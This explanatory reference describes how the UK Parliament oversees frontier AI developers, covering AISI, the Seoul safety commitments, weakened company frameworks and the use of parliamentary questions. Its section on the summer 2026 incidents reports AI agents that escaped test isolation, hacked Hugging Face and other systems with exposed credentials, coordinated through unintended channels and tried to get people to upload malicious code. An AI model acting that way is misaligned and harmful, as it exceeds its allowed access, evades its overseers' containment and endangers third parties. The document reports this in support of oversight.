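# How the UK Parliament oversees frontier AI companies, and how voluntary AI commitments could be enforced

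## Parliament, the government and the companies that build frontier AI

A frontier AI developer is a company that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can write software, answer questions in most fields and, increasingly, carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. The four most prominent in British politics are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. All four have made safety promises to governments, the best known of which are the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. No UK statute or contract obliges them to keep those promises. Banks and water companies have regulators with legal powers over them, so it is much clearer what Parliament can do when one of them falls short than when an AI developer does.

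Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, where its founders started it in 2010, but it belongs to Google's American parent company, Alphabet. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have their headquarters in California and keep offices and staff in London. In October 2026, the Indian Express article *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* described Britain as home to no major AI developer, which is accurate about ownership but less so about where people work. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which now leads on AI, reported in *Guardrails for growth* (November 2026) that most of the leading models come from firms with headquarters in the United States or China, outside UK jurisdiction. MPs can invite someone from a company's London office, but that person may not decide what the company trains or releases.

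### Who answers to Parliament

Parliament and the government are different bodies. Parliament consists of the House of Commons, whose 650 members (MPs) are elected, and the House of Lords, whose members (peers) are mostly appointed. Both Houses debate and amend bills, and the Commons has the final say on most of them. The government consists of the prime minister and the other ministers, who run the government departments. Nearly all ministers are MPs or peers, and they stay in office only while the government has the confidence of the Commons.

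That condition gives Parliament power over ministers, who have to answer questions in their House, explain themselves to committees and ask Parliament for the laws and money they want. Companies have no such obligations, but a committee can call their executives to give evidence, and Parliament can pass a law that puts duties on them, usually with a regulator to enforce it. If neither has happened, an MP who wants to know whether a developer has kept a promise has to ask a minister, who may know only what the company has chosen to share.

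In an April 2026 letter, Kanishka Narayan, now the AI minister, gave the official position that global technology companies, however large, remain private actors subject to laws that Parliament sets and independent regulators enforce (Computer Weekly, *Science, Innovation and Technology committee chair questions UK’s tech sovereignty approach*, 2026). This correctly describes the constitution, but Parliament has not yet legislated on frontier AI safety.

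Select committees do much of Parliament's detailed work. They are cross-party groups of MPs or peers appointed by their House to investigate a subject, take evidence and publish reports. Most Commons committees shadow a single department. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee (BIST Committee), chaired by the Labour MP Liam Byrne, examines the spending, administration and policy of the department of the same name. Other committees have wider remits. The Joint Committee on Human Rights (JCHR), chaired by the Labour MP Alex Sobel, has members from both Houses and follows human rights issues wherever they arise, while the Liaison Committee brings together the chairs of the other committees to question the prime minister. All-party parliamentary groups (APPGs) are informal groups of interested MPs and peers and, unlike select committees, have no official powers.

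### The AI Security Institute

One public body in Britain has the main job of testing frontier models for dangerous abilities. Rishi Sunak's government set it up as the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, the month of the international AI summit at Bletchley Park. Narayan (2026) told the Commons in *Artificial intelligence update* that its purpose is to build a scientific understanding of the capabilities and risks of the most advanced systems, work with developers on security before release, and give ministers independent evidence. In an October speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) said it has over a hundred technical experts. Its American counterpart gets about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British body's budget, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

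On 14 February 2025 the government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, keeping the abbreviation AISI. In a statement to Parliament, a minister said the institute would work on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and that a new team would work with the Home Office on criminal misuse. In its *AI Now statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* (2025), the AI Now Institute interpreted the change as a sign that the government was turning its attention to the use of frontier AI in defence and national security.

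AISI has no statutory basis. It cannot block a model's release or compel a company to hand over a model, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that giving it the power to compel access would take legislation. AISI gets early access to models through voluntary agreements with developers. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee pointed out that such agreements do not guarantee that AISI will see a new model before the public does or hear about an incident. They also do not guarantee that a company will act if AISI's assessment of a model is worse than the company's.

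The arrangement came under strain in the autumn of 2026. In early August Narayan had told Reuters that Britain's access to models before release was "really, really unique" and shared only by the US, according to ITPro's *Reports*. On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked the frontier developers to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had finished their own reviews. Cavanaugh and Camilleri say access returned after 17 days. It is unclear how much access AISI lost in the meantime, because ministers never confirmed a general loss. But according to The Indian Express, AISI disclosed in a September letter that Anthropic had given no organisation outside the US access to its Mythos 5.1 model.

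On 12 October Narayan announced that AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He added that a country reliant on someone else's technology must be realistic about how permanent any such outcome is. No developer broke British law by holding a model back, and no British minister could have ordered it to do otherwise.

### What the law covers instead

The UK has no statute on frontier AI safety, and the AI bill that Labour promised on entering government in 2024 has not appeared. Instead, general laws apply to AI. Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, lists data protection, intellectual property, employment, product liability, consumer protection and the rules of particular sectors. Different bodies enforce different laws. For example, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) polices the use of personal data, Ofcom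 enforces the online safety rules, and the Financial Conduct Authority supervises banks and insurers whether or not they use AI.

Ministers have defended this arrangement for years. *AI regulation in the UK*, by the law firm Bird & Bird, quotes Baroness Lloyd, then a technology minister, telling the Lords in November 2025 that "AI is already regulated in the UK". Narayan (2026) gave the reasoning the following February in *Artificial Intelligence*, an answer to a parliamentary question, saying that AI is a general-purpose technology with many applications, so the vast majority of systems should be regulated at the point of use.

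Leaving existing regulators to oversee AI at the point of use seems sensible for most uses. A model that screens job applicants and a model that reads X-rays raise different problems, and regulators who already know those fields are better placed to judge them than a new AI regulator would be. The approach works badly for the stage that matters most with frontier models, when a developer trains a model, tests it privately and decides whether to publish it, because there is not yet any point of use to regulate. The JCHR concluded in September 2026 that regulators have no powers to test AI systems before release, or to prevent the release of one that poses unacceptable risks, according to ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*.

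After the summer's incidents, described below, the ICO said that it was in regular supervisory contact with OpenAI and Anthropic, knew of the hacking and was "monitoring developments closely", ITPro reported. The ICO's remit is personal data, so an AI system that breaks out of a test concerns it only where personal data are at stake.

The government has since moved a little, committing on 12 October to consider stronger protections, including ways to identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses (Cabinet Office, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*, 2026). Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches AI and society, found no new regulatory power, timetable or obligation on developers in the announcement (ITPro, *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*).

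### What changed in 2026

Sources written before July 2026 are likely to name the wrong department, and often the wrong committee. Andy Burnham succeeded Keir Starmer as prime minister on 20 July and on his first day abolished the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which had been responsible for AI policy since 2023. The Commons rearranged its committees to match in September. The government's fact sheet, *Machinery of Government changes*, and its list of *Ministerial Appointments* (2026) set out most of the new arrangement.

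| Subject | Before | Now |
|---|---|---|
| AI strategy and AISI | DSIT | Cabinet Office, under Louise Haigh |
| Science and innovation | DSIT | Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (BIST), under Jonathan Reynolds |
| Online safety and telecoms | DSIT | Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, under Lisa Nandy |
| Minister for AI | Kanishka Narayan, a junior minister in DSIT | Narayan, jointly in the Cabinet Office and BIST, attending Cabinet |
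| Committee for business policy | Business and Trade Committee | BIST Committee |
| Committee for science policy | Science, Innovation and Technology Committee | Science and Technology Committee |

The Cabinet Office supports the prime minister and co-ordinates the other departments, so the move brought AISI closer to the centre of government. At the end of November, AISI's website still placed the institute in DSIT, in the footer of the page where its directors published their advice to the new prime minister, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026).

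Narayan's seat at the Cabinet table was also new. Burnham admitted to the Liaison Committee on 30 November that he "had to be persuaded" to create it, according to LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*. At the same hearing he announced a Cabinet committee on AI, a group of ministers whose decisions bind the whole government. International Business Times UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards* (2026) reported that he would chair it. The new committee reversed part of his reorganisation. In September he had abolished the Cabinet committee on digital and technology, which left no Cabinet committee with a specific brief for science or technology, according to Research Agenda's *Science committee to go back to its old remit* (2026).

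The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee survived the end of DSIT, the department it had shadowed, but it was renamed and its formal remit shrank to the Government Office for Science, the small office that supports the government's chief scientific adviser. The Hansard Society, which studies Parliament, records that an earlier science committee was converted in the same way when its department disappeared in 2009.

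Markson (2026) reported in *Committee chair seeks answers on DSIT breakup* that Dame Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chairs the committee, had warned that splitting DSIT risked fragmenting policy, and that she had obtained assurances that the committee's work would continue. So far the work has continued. At the end of October the Science and Technology Committee had nine inquiries under way and was expecting to hear from ministers in the culture, health and education departments, none of which it formally shadows.

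The BIST Committee has nonetheless taken over the lead on frontier AI. It announced a long-term inquiry into AI in October and published *Guardrails for growth* on 18 November. Its remit is an imperfect fit, because it shadows BIST while AISI and AI strategy sit in the Cabinet Office. Narayan's joint post helps to reduce this mismatch, and AISI gave evidence to the committee's first hearing alongside senior officials.

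### The incidents of summer 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped an environment built to test their hacking skills and broken into Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. OpenAI later found that they had also used exposed passwords or keys on other services. The news prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. It found that some of its models had reached the internet and compromised the systems of three organisations because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, according to Mondaq (2026), a legal commentary site. Meta and AISI reported similar incidents; AISI had deliberately given its agents (AI systems that act on their own towards a goal) internet access. In his statement to the Commons on 7 September, Narayan described agents that exploited a previously unknown flaw to break out of isolation, hundreds of agents that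 co-ordinated over several days through unintended channels, and attempts to get real people to upload malicious code. He stressed that all of this happened in testing or development, in some cases with safeguards deliberately lowered, and that known security measures would almost certainly have prevented it.

His reassurance is also a little worrying, because if ordinary precautions would have contained the agents, then some of the best-funded companies in the world, and the government's own institute, had not taken them. By Narayan's account, the affected organisations had met their own countries' cyber security standards, so the weak point was containment by the developer, the area UK law covers least. MPs were also relying on disclosures that no AI-specific UK rule required. On 4 September Onwurah sent Narayan a list of questions, which the House of Commons published as *AI safety and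 ARIA governance* (2026). She asked what reporting requirements applied to such incidents, and whether the government still believed that the companies' voluntary commitments were sufficient.

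## What the companies promised and how far they have kept to it

Onwurah's question, whether the companies' voluntary commitments were still sufficient, covers several overlapping sets of promises to different governments. The Frontier AI Safety Commitments of May 2024 are the most useful to an MP, because they have a public text, a deadline and a list of signatories, and because the British government announced them. Two other sets came earlier, and one was already in trouble by the time of the Seoul summit.

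### The pledges before Seoul

In July 2023 the White House announced eight commitments by seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) list the commitments in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* The companies promised to attack their own models to find dangerous behaviour (known as red-teaming), to share what they learned about risks with each other and with governments, and to protect model weights, the numbers that hold what a model has learned in training. They also promised to reward outsiders who report flaws, develop ways to tell when sound or pictures are AI-generated, report publicly on what their models can and cannot do, research the harm AI might do to society, and help with problems such as climate change and cancer.

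Wang and colleagues point out that nobody set up a way to monitor these promises. The companies made them to the American government, so Parliament had no part in them. But the Seoul text restates nearly all of them as "current best practices", and its signatories reaffirmed them.

At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, four developers agreed to give access to their models for testing before release. In late April 2024, Politico reported that three of the four had yet to give AISI the agreed access, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024). Computer Weekly asked the responsible department when it would push for mandatory commitments, and the department replied that the agreements reached in Seoul "speak for themselves".

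### The Frontier AI Safety Commitments

On 21 May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced the first 16 signatories. Nine were American: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, IBM and Inflection AI. Naver and Samsung Electronics came from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France and Zhipu.ai from China. According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, four more joined later: 01.AI, Magic, MiniMax and NVIDIA. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba have never signed.

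Each signatory promised to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the next AI summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. Eight numbered clauses describe how the company should handle those risks. The table follows the copy of *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) in AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents.

| Clause | What the company promises | Could an outsider see a breach? |
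|---|---|---|
| I | To assess the risks of its frontier models before deploying them and, "as appropriate", before and during training | In part. Anyone can notice a release with no published assessment, but not a careless assessment or one that the company skipped during training |
| II | To set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable, explain how it chose them, give examples, and check whether its models have crossed them | Yes, if the thresholds or the explanation are missing. Whether a model has crossed one depends mainly on the company's own tests |
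| III | To explain how it will choose and apply safeguards that keep risks within the thresholds, including security for unreleased model weights | Yes, if the explanation is missing. The safeguards themselves are mostly out of sight |
| IV | To set out what it will do if a model reaches a threshold, and not to develop or deploy the model at all if safeguards cannot keep the risk below it | Yes, if the procedure is missing. Very rarely, if the company goes ahead with a model it should have stopped |
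| V | To keep investing in its ability to carry out clauses I to IV | Hardly ever, because the clause sets no amount |
| VI | To keep to clauses I to V and assign roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources | Only if staff or journalists reveal it |
| VII | To be open about how it carries out clauses I to VI, with exceptions for risk and commercial secrets, and to share more detail with trusted bodies | In part. Silence is visible, but an outsider cannot tell whether the company had good reason for it |
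| VIII | To explain how, "if at all", outsiders help to assess its risks, its framework and its adherence to the framework | Yes, although a company that involves nobody complies by admitting it |

The definite promises are mostly to publish documents. Anyone can check whether a framework contains thresholds, examples and a procedure, and whether it was published on time. The promises about conduct depend much more on the company's own judgement. The phrase "as appropriate" appears four times in the eight clauses, and the text does not define a severe risk.

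Clause IV contains the most demanding promise, not to develop or deploy a model whose risks the company cannot bring below the threshold. But the company sets the threshold, tests the model, decides how much its safeguards reduce the danger and judges whether the remaining risk is small enough. If it did any of this badly or dishonestly, the public would still see much the same thing, a new model and a statement that the safeguards are adequate. An outsider could detect the breach only if the company's published results contradicted its decision or an employee spoke up. The *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) warns that this conflict of interest may lead companies to underestimate risks, deliberately or not, to stay below a threshold.

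Clause VI is just as hard to check. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI disputed the report and said that the team remained. A member of the public cannot settle that disagreement, let alone judge whether the company's remaining resources are "sufficient".

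Clause VII lets a company withhold information if publishing it would increase risk, or if the information is commercially sensitive and disclosing it would do harm out of proportion to the benefit to society. Both exceptions are reasonable in principle. For example, a developer should not publish instructions for getting dangerous help from its model. But the company itself decides whether the exceptions apply. The clause also sets no date for publishing test results, which is part of why MPs and Google could disagree about Gemini 2.5 Pro. The next section covers that dispute.

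Under Clause VII, a company that withholds information from the public should still share it with trusted actors, including its "home government", which the text defines as the government of the country where it has its headquarters. Britain helped to launch the commitments, but none of the 20 signatories has its headquarters there. Google DeepMind does, but Google is the signatory. AISI may count as another trusted actor, but a company that showed its confidential results only to the US government could still claim to have kept its word. The clause therefore seems to permit developers to keep new models from AISI for a time, as the White House asked them to do in September 2026.

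The introduction to the commitments also allows the companies to change their approach if they publicly explain the change and their reasons for it. So a company can weaken its framework and arguably still keep to the text, but not without a public explanation. Anyone with both versions of the framework can check this.

Finally, the clauses apply only to frontier AI, defined as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. A signatory whose models lag behind could argue that the clauses don't cover any of them.

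### The memoranda of understanding

The government has also signed memoranda of understanding with individual developers, including Anthropic in February 2025, OpenAI in July 2025 and Google DeepMind in December 2025. They deal largely with investment, public services and scientific research, and also mention co-operation with AISI. Each memorandum records what the two sides intend to do but is not a contract, so neither side can sue the other for failing to do it.

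In practice the memoranda give ministers a named partner, some agreed subjects and grounds to complain, but they do not legally oblige a developer to hand over a particular model, wait for AISI's results before a release or report an incident. Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI despite its memorandum, which gave the government nothing to enforce.

### Who published a framework

Twelve of the 20 signatories have published a safety framework, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI. Six have published no framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai. IBM has summarised its existing AI governance without a framework for severe risks, and Samsung has published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. METR lists these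 two separately, while *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) also counts them as failures, making eight of the 20. The stricter count seems fairer, because the signatories were asked for a framework focused on severe risks.

Some of the twelve companies published their frameworks late. xAI had only a draft in February 2025 and published its final version in August. An earlier copy of METR's list has NVIDIA among the companies without a framework.

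The commitments set no penalty for missing the deadline and make nobody responsible for announcing who missed it. The official page, the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), was last updated on 7 February 2025, three days before the deadline, to add new signatories. An MP who wants to know which companies delivered therefore has to rely on METR, a private organisation in another country.

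### What the studies found

The commitments provide for no auditor, so the evidence on compliance comes from outside researchers. They have measured different things, and none has directly tested whether companies kept the Seoul commitments.

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, a non-profit that rates companies' risk management, scored the 12 published frameworks against 65 criteria. They adapted the criteria from industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. One criterion is whether the company states the maximum risk it will accept, perhaps as a number of deaths. Two researchers did the first scoring, and two others checked it for consistency. The median score was 18%, and no company scored above 34%.

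The industry's youth explains only part of the shortfall in those scores. The researchers held AI companies to standards that other industries took decades to reach, but a company that matched the best of its rivals on every criterion would have scored 54%.

The Seoul commitments add to clause II that it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached", yet all 12 companies scored below 25% on defining acceptable risk in terms that outsiders could verify. They tended to use words such as "severe" without defining them. On clause IV, most frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" about pausing development, and company executives usually had the power to make the final decisions. No company promised to let outside evaluators write their reports without interference. Measures against losing control of a model, which the summer's escapes made a more pressing concern,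 were the weakest part of the safeguards, with a median score of 6%.

The study's main limit is that it scores companies' written frameworks, not their behaviour, so a careful company with a terse framework would score below a careless one with a fluent framework. xAI committed in its framework to share evaluation results, but released Grok 4 without a model card, where developers usually report them. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI helped G42 write its framework, which came third.

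Wang and colleagues looked instead at what companies had shown they were doing, though for the White House commitments. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched each company's public documents up to the end of 2024. The 16 companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, scored lowest, at 13%. The average for protecting model weights was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

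A zero in this study means that the researchers found no public evidence, so the company may still have kept its promise. Only one of the eight commitments asked the companies to report publicly, and a company has good reasons not to describe its security in detail. Some of the 16 also build few models of their own. A high score does not show that the pledge made a difference, since the company might have done the same things anyway. Wang and colleagues recommend that signatories publish a report six months after making a commitment on what they did about each part of it. The Seoul commitments require no such report beyond the framework itself.

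The Future of Life Institute (FLI), an American non-profit that campaigns for tighter control of AI, grades companies twice a year. Its July 2026 index covered nine developers. Seven researchers and governance experts graded them on risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (preparation for threats to humanity's survival), governance and information sharing, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. They used public data and the companies' answers to a survey, which Mistral, Alibaba, xAI and DeepSeek did not return. Mistral objected that the method did not suit its approach of releasing models that anyone can download and modify.

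The table shows FLI's grades alongside SaferAI's scores for the frameworks. The FLI grades are as reported in the Korean newspaper Seoul Shinmun by 민 (2026), *AI 기업, 개발 매몰돼 안전은 후퇴* (roughly, "AI companies retreat on safety").

| Company | Score for the text of its framework | FLI grade, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | C+ |
| OpenAI | 33% | C |
| Meta | 21% | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C |
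| xAI | 16% | F |
| Mistral AI | No framework | F |

Meta and Google DeepMind swap places between the columns because Meta's framework makes more explicit promises, while FLI also credits work outside a company's framework. FLI's grade is a judgement of a company's overall safety record, and two of the nine companies it graded never signed the Seoul commitments, so an MP should not quote it as a measure of compliance.

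### Frameworks that became weaker

FLI also reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had recently weakened or dropped red lines, the levels of risk at which they had said they would stop development. The companies differ considerably in what they changed and how well they explained it.

Before OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it had said that it would not release a model presenting more than a "medium risk". Fortune (2025) reported that under the new version it would consider releasing a model with a "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) described the revision as a sharper focus on the risks that matter most, with stronger requirements for reducing them. In August 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI announced another rewrite because its models were approaching or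 reaching the document's critical thresholds. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company said that it was also strengthening its monitoring and safeguards, and that these measures were not simply a reaction to the incident. That may well be true, but a threshold is less convincing as a limit if the company rewrites the document around the time its models reach it.

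xAI provides a starker example. Its draft of February 2025 contained specific thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Grok 4, released in July, exceeded the draft's threshold for cyber-attacks, and the final framework in August left the thresholds out. The order of events does not prove the motive. The final version also replaced "would" with "may" in many places, and it dropped a commitment to have outsiders test the safeguards. Google DeepMind, in the third version of its framework, removed several precise definitions. One threshold had described AI that speeds up AI research substantially, for example to twice the rate of 2020 to 2024, and the new version compared it only with "historical rates". The company also replaced the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function" and allowed itself to take competitors' risks into account when deciding on a release.

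Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for the changes at xAI or Google DeepMind. They note that a company may simplify a public document while its internal practice stays the same or improves. But both companies promised in Seoul to explain publicly any change in their approach, and on this evidence neither kept that promise.

Anthropic did explain at length why it changed its policy. Under the earlier version, it would have stopped training a model that reached a certain threshold unless it could be confident of safety. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, replaced this with a list of steps the company plans to take whatever its rivals do and a list of more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which it "cannot commit to following" alone. Anthropic argues that the danger to society depends on all developers together.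 In its view, if a careful company paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do safety research or advance the public benefit. In place of the old commitment, Anthropic now publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it says are not hard commitments, and a report on the risks of its models every three to six months.

People who take these risks seriously disagreed about the change. GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, concluded in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that it is better to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments that the company won't follow in practice, but worried that other developers would use the change as an excuse. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz gave Anthropic credit for admitting the change in advance, but still thought that it had broken promises on which other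 people had relied, which would make future agreements between companies and governments harder. Both accept that the old promise would not have survived real commercial pressure.

It is less clear whether the change also broke the Seoul commitments. Clause IV has no exception for what competitors do. But the commitments let companies change their approach if they give reasons, and Anthropic gave many. They also let companies consider "other relevant risk factors" when defining thresholds, so a company could count a risk only if rivals have not already created it. Meta's framework works this way, since its threshold applies only if a model would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe. If several companies set their thresholds relative to each other, one that lowers its standards lowers them for all. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has pointed out the opposite problem, that a company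 with fixed thresholds loses ground to rivals with looser ones.

Nine months later Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models, although it had made no commitment to do so. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in an essay on 30 November 2026 that the pause was meant to let safety and security measures keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The pause is evidence that a company can act responsibly without a rule, but Anthropic can end it whenever it chooses. Amodei does not seem to think such decisions are enough, since the essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), also proposes principles for AI legislation.

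Outsiders also depend on companies to disclose their own lapses. In October 2024 Anthropic published a review of its first year under the policy and reported several, including a round of tests finished three days late and some tests that lacked basic techniques for drawing out what a model can do. The company judged that these lapses had added no more than minimal risk. It may be right, but outsiders could not check that judgement, and they would not have known about the lapses if Anthropic had not disclosed them.

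### When a commitment is enforceable

In the rest of this reference, a commitment is enforceable only if someone can see a breach, someone has the authority to judge it, and a consequence follows. The *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* similarly recommends that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds and governments should be able to enforce them.

The promise to publish a framework by February 2025 meets the first condition, because anyone could see that Mistral had not done so. It does not meet the other two, because no minister or regulator had the authority to rule on the breach and Mistral faced no penalty. The promise in clause IV not to release a dangerous model usually meets none of the three.

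Bad publicity puts some pressure on companies that want to recruit good researchers and stay on good terms with governments. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic credits its own first policy with prompting OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write theirs. But bad publicity did not stop the leading developers from loosening their red lines, and FLI still ranked Anthropic first less than five months after the company gave up its promise to pause. Some foreign laws now set fines for companies that breach their own frameworks, as a later section explains, whereas in Britain an MP who spots a breach has to start by asking about it.

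## Questions to ministers, cross-party groups and public letters

MPs can put parliamentary questions only to ministers, not to companies such as OpenAI or Google, and only about matters for which the government is responsible. An MP who suspects that a company skipped its safety tests therefore has to ask what the minister knows about those tests. Cross-party groups and public letters can address a company directly, but the company is free to ignore them. Almost any MP or peer can use these tools with little effort, but they work only if the minister or company chooses to answer.

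### How questions work

MPs and peers use written questions to get specific information about a department's work, policies and activities, according to the *Iqbal Mohamed* page on Parallel Parliament, a website that republishes parliamentary records. Ministers answer oral questions in the chamber, where they also have to respond to a follow-up.

| Type of question in the Commons | When the minister answers | Can the MP follow up? |
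|---|---|---|
| Written | Usually within about a working week | Only by tabling another question |
| Oral | On the department's day for questions, roughly every five weeks | Yes, once, without giving notice |
| Urgent | The same day, if the Speaker agrees that the matter is urgent | Yes, and other MPs can join in |

The Ministerial Code, the prime minister's rulebook for ministers, requires them to give Parliament accurate information and to be as open as possible. They may still decline to answer, typically because of national security, commercial confidentiality or the cost of finding out. The Speaker does not rule on whether an answer is good enough. A dissatisfied MP can ask again in different words, complain to the Commons Procedure Committee or make a freedom of information request, which can be refused on much the same grounds.

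The number of written questions also doubled between 2024 and 2025, according to The Spectator Australia's *Parliament’s artificial scrutiny* (2026), and Commons clerks blamed AI. The general election interrupted Parliament in 2024, so some of the increase would have happened anyway. But a department with twice as many questions to answer will probably rely more on stock replies, which questions about AI regulation already tend to get. In November 2025, for instance, an MP asked whether the government had assessed the benefits of a duty of candour that would require AI developers to publicly disclose any biases they found in their algorithms or training data. Narayan replied eight days later that a range of existing rules applied.

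### The question ministers would not answer

Google DeepMind had given AISI access to its Gemini 3 model before release. In early January 2026 an MP asked whether AISI had received equivalent access to the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta.

This was about as good as a written question on the subject can be, because it named the companies, asked about things that had already happened, and the minister could have answered with four yes-or-no replies. On 14 January Narayan replied that the government did not give a "running commentary" on which models AISI was testing or could access, because of commercial and security sensitivities. He added that AISI aimed to publish results where possible.

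Some secrecy is reasonable. A developer may not want its rivals to know that a new model is nearly ready, and it might share less with AISI if it expected ministers to announce every test. But the question was about models already available to the public, so an answer could not have revealed a release date. A plain yes or no also seems unlikely to have helped an attacker. A "no" would, however, have embarrassed the company and perhaps the government, which presents AISI's access as proof that the voluntary approach works.

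By September the government was volunteering information about which models AISI was testing. After the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had kept Mythos 5.1 from AISI, a Cabinet Office spokesperson said that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release the week before, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026) reports that an AISI director then confirmed in a letter to Liam Byrne that Anthropic had withheld Mythos 5.1 and that AISI had tested Astra. In October Narayan named Gemini 4 Argon as a model under evaluation, though The Indian Express noted that the announcement did not name all the other models.

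The sensitivities may have differed from case to case, and OpenAI may have agreed to the disclosure, but the facts were of the same type as those Narayan had refused to give in January. The difference seems to be that the press had already published the bad news and the government had good news to set against it. An MP who gets a refusal should therefore ask again after a leak or a company announcement, or persuade a committee chair to write.

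Oral questions allow only a little more pressure. On 20 May 2026 the MP Iqbal Mohamed asked Narayan whether relying on voluntary commitments through AISI was insufficient, and what steps the government would take towards enforceable, internationally agreed standards. According to Parallel Parliament's *Oral Answers to Questions* (2026), Narayan cited the regulations that apply to AI at the point of use, then powers in the Crime and Policing Act 2026 to bring unregulated chatbots under rules on illegal content. Neither covers what a developer does before releasing a model. Mohamed could not point this out because he had already used his one follow-up to ask the question.

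### The written statement of September 2026

Ministers can also inform Parliament on their own initiative. They make an oral statement in the chamber, where MPs can question them, or publish a written one, which involves no questioning. Narayan published his update of 7 September 2026 on the summer's incidents as a written statement (HCWS314). The government made the same statement in the House of Lords.

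Three days earlier, the committee chair Chi Onwurah had sent Narayan the letter quoted at the end of the first section. In the letter, which the House of Commons published, she gave him until 18 September to reply and said she intended to make both her letter and his response public. A chair's letter has advantages over a written question, because it can set out several linked questions with some background, and a failure to reply is easier to notice. Onwurah also asked how the government was managing a conflict of interest involving Matt Clifford, a former adviser to the prime minister on AI. Clifford chairs the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a public body that funds ambitious research, and planned to stay in that post while taking a global lobbying role at Anthropic.

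The statement gives more detail than any answer to a written question. AISI's testing had found that the length of hacking tasks frontier models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, and that the most recent models were substantially ahead of that trend. Narayan told MPs that the government had committed £115 million to two programmes, one on AI and biological threats and one to build its ability to respond to incidents involving AI agents. He also acknowledged AISI's own incident and said the institute had stopped the relevant work, had investigated and published the results, and was now restricting internet access and monitoring its tests in real time.

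He promised to consider whether protections for autonomous AI systems needed strengthening through a cyber security framework, a forthcoming statutory code or technical guidance. These mostly help organisations that run computer systems defend themselves. The statement contains no new duty on AI developers and does not address Onwurah's questions about reporting requirements and voluntary commitments. He would have found it harder to leave these out if he had been answering questions in the chamber.

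### The prime minister before the Liaison Committee

The Liaison Committee can question the prime minister for longer than any MP can in the chamber. Its members chair other committees, so they know their subjects, and they can return to a point until they get an answer or a plain refusal. In March 2026, a dozen of them, including Byrne and Onwurah, questioned Keir Starmer, then prime minister, and the transcript contains 107 numbered questions (Liaison Committee's *Work of the Prime Minister* (2026)).

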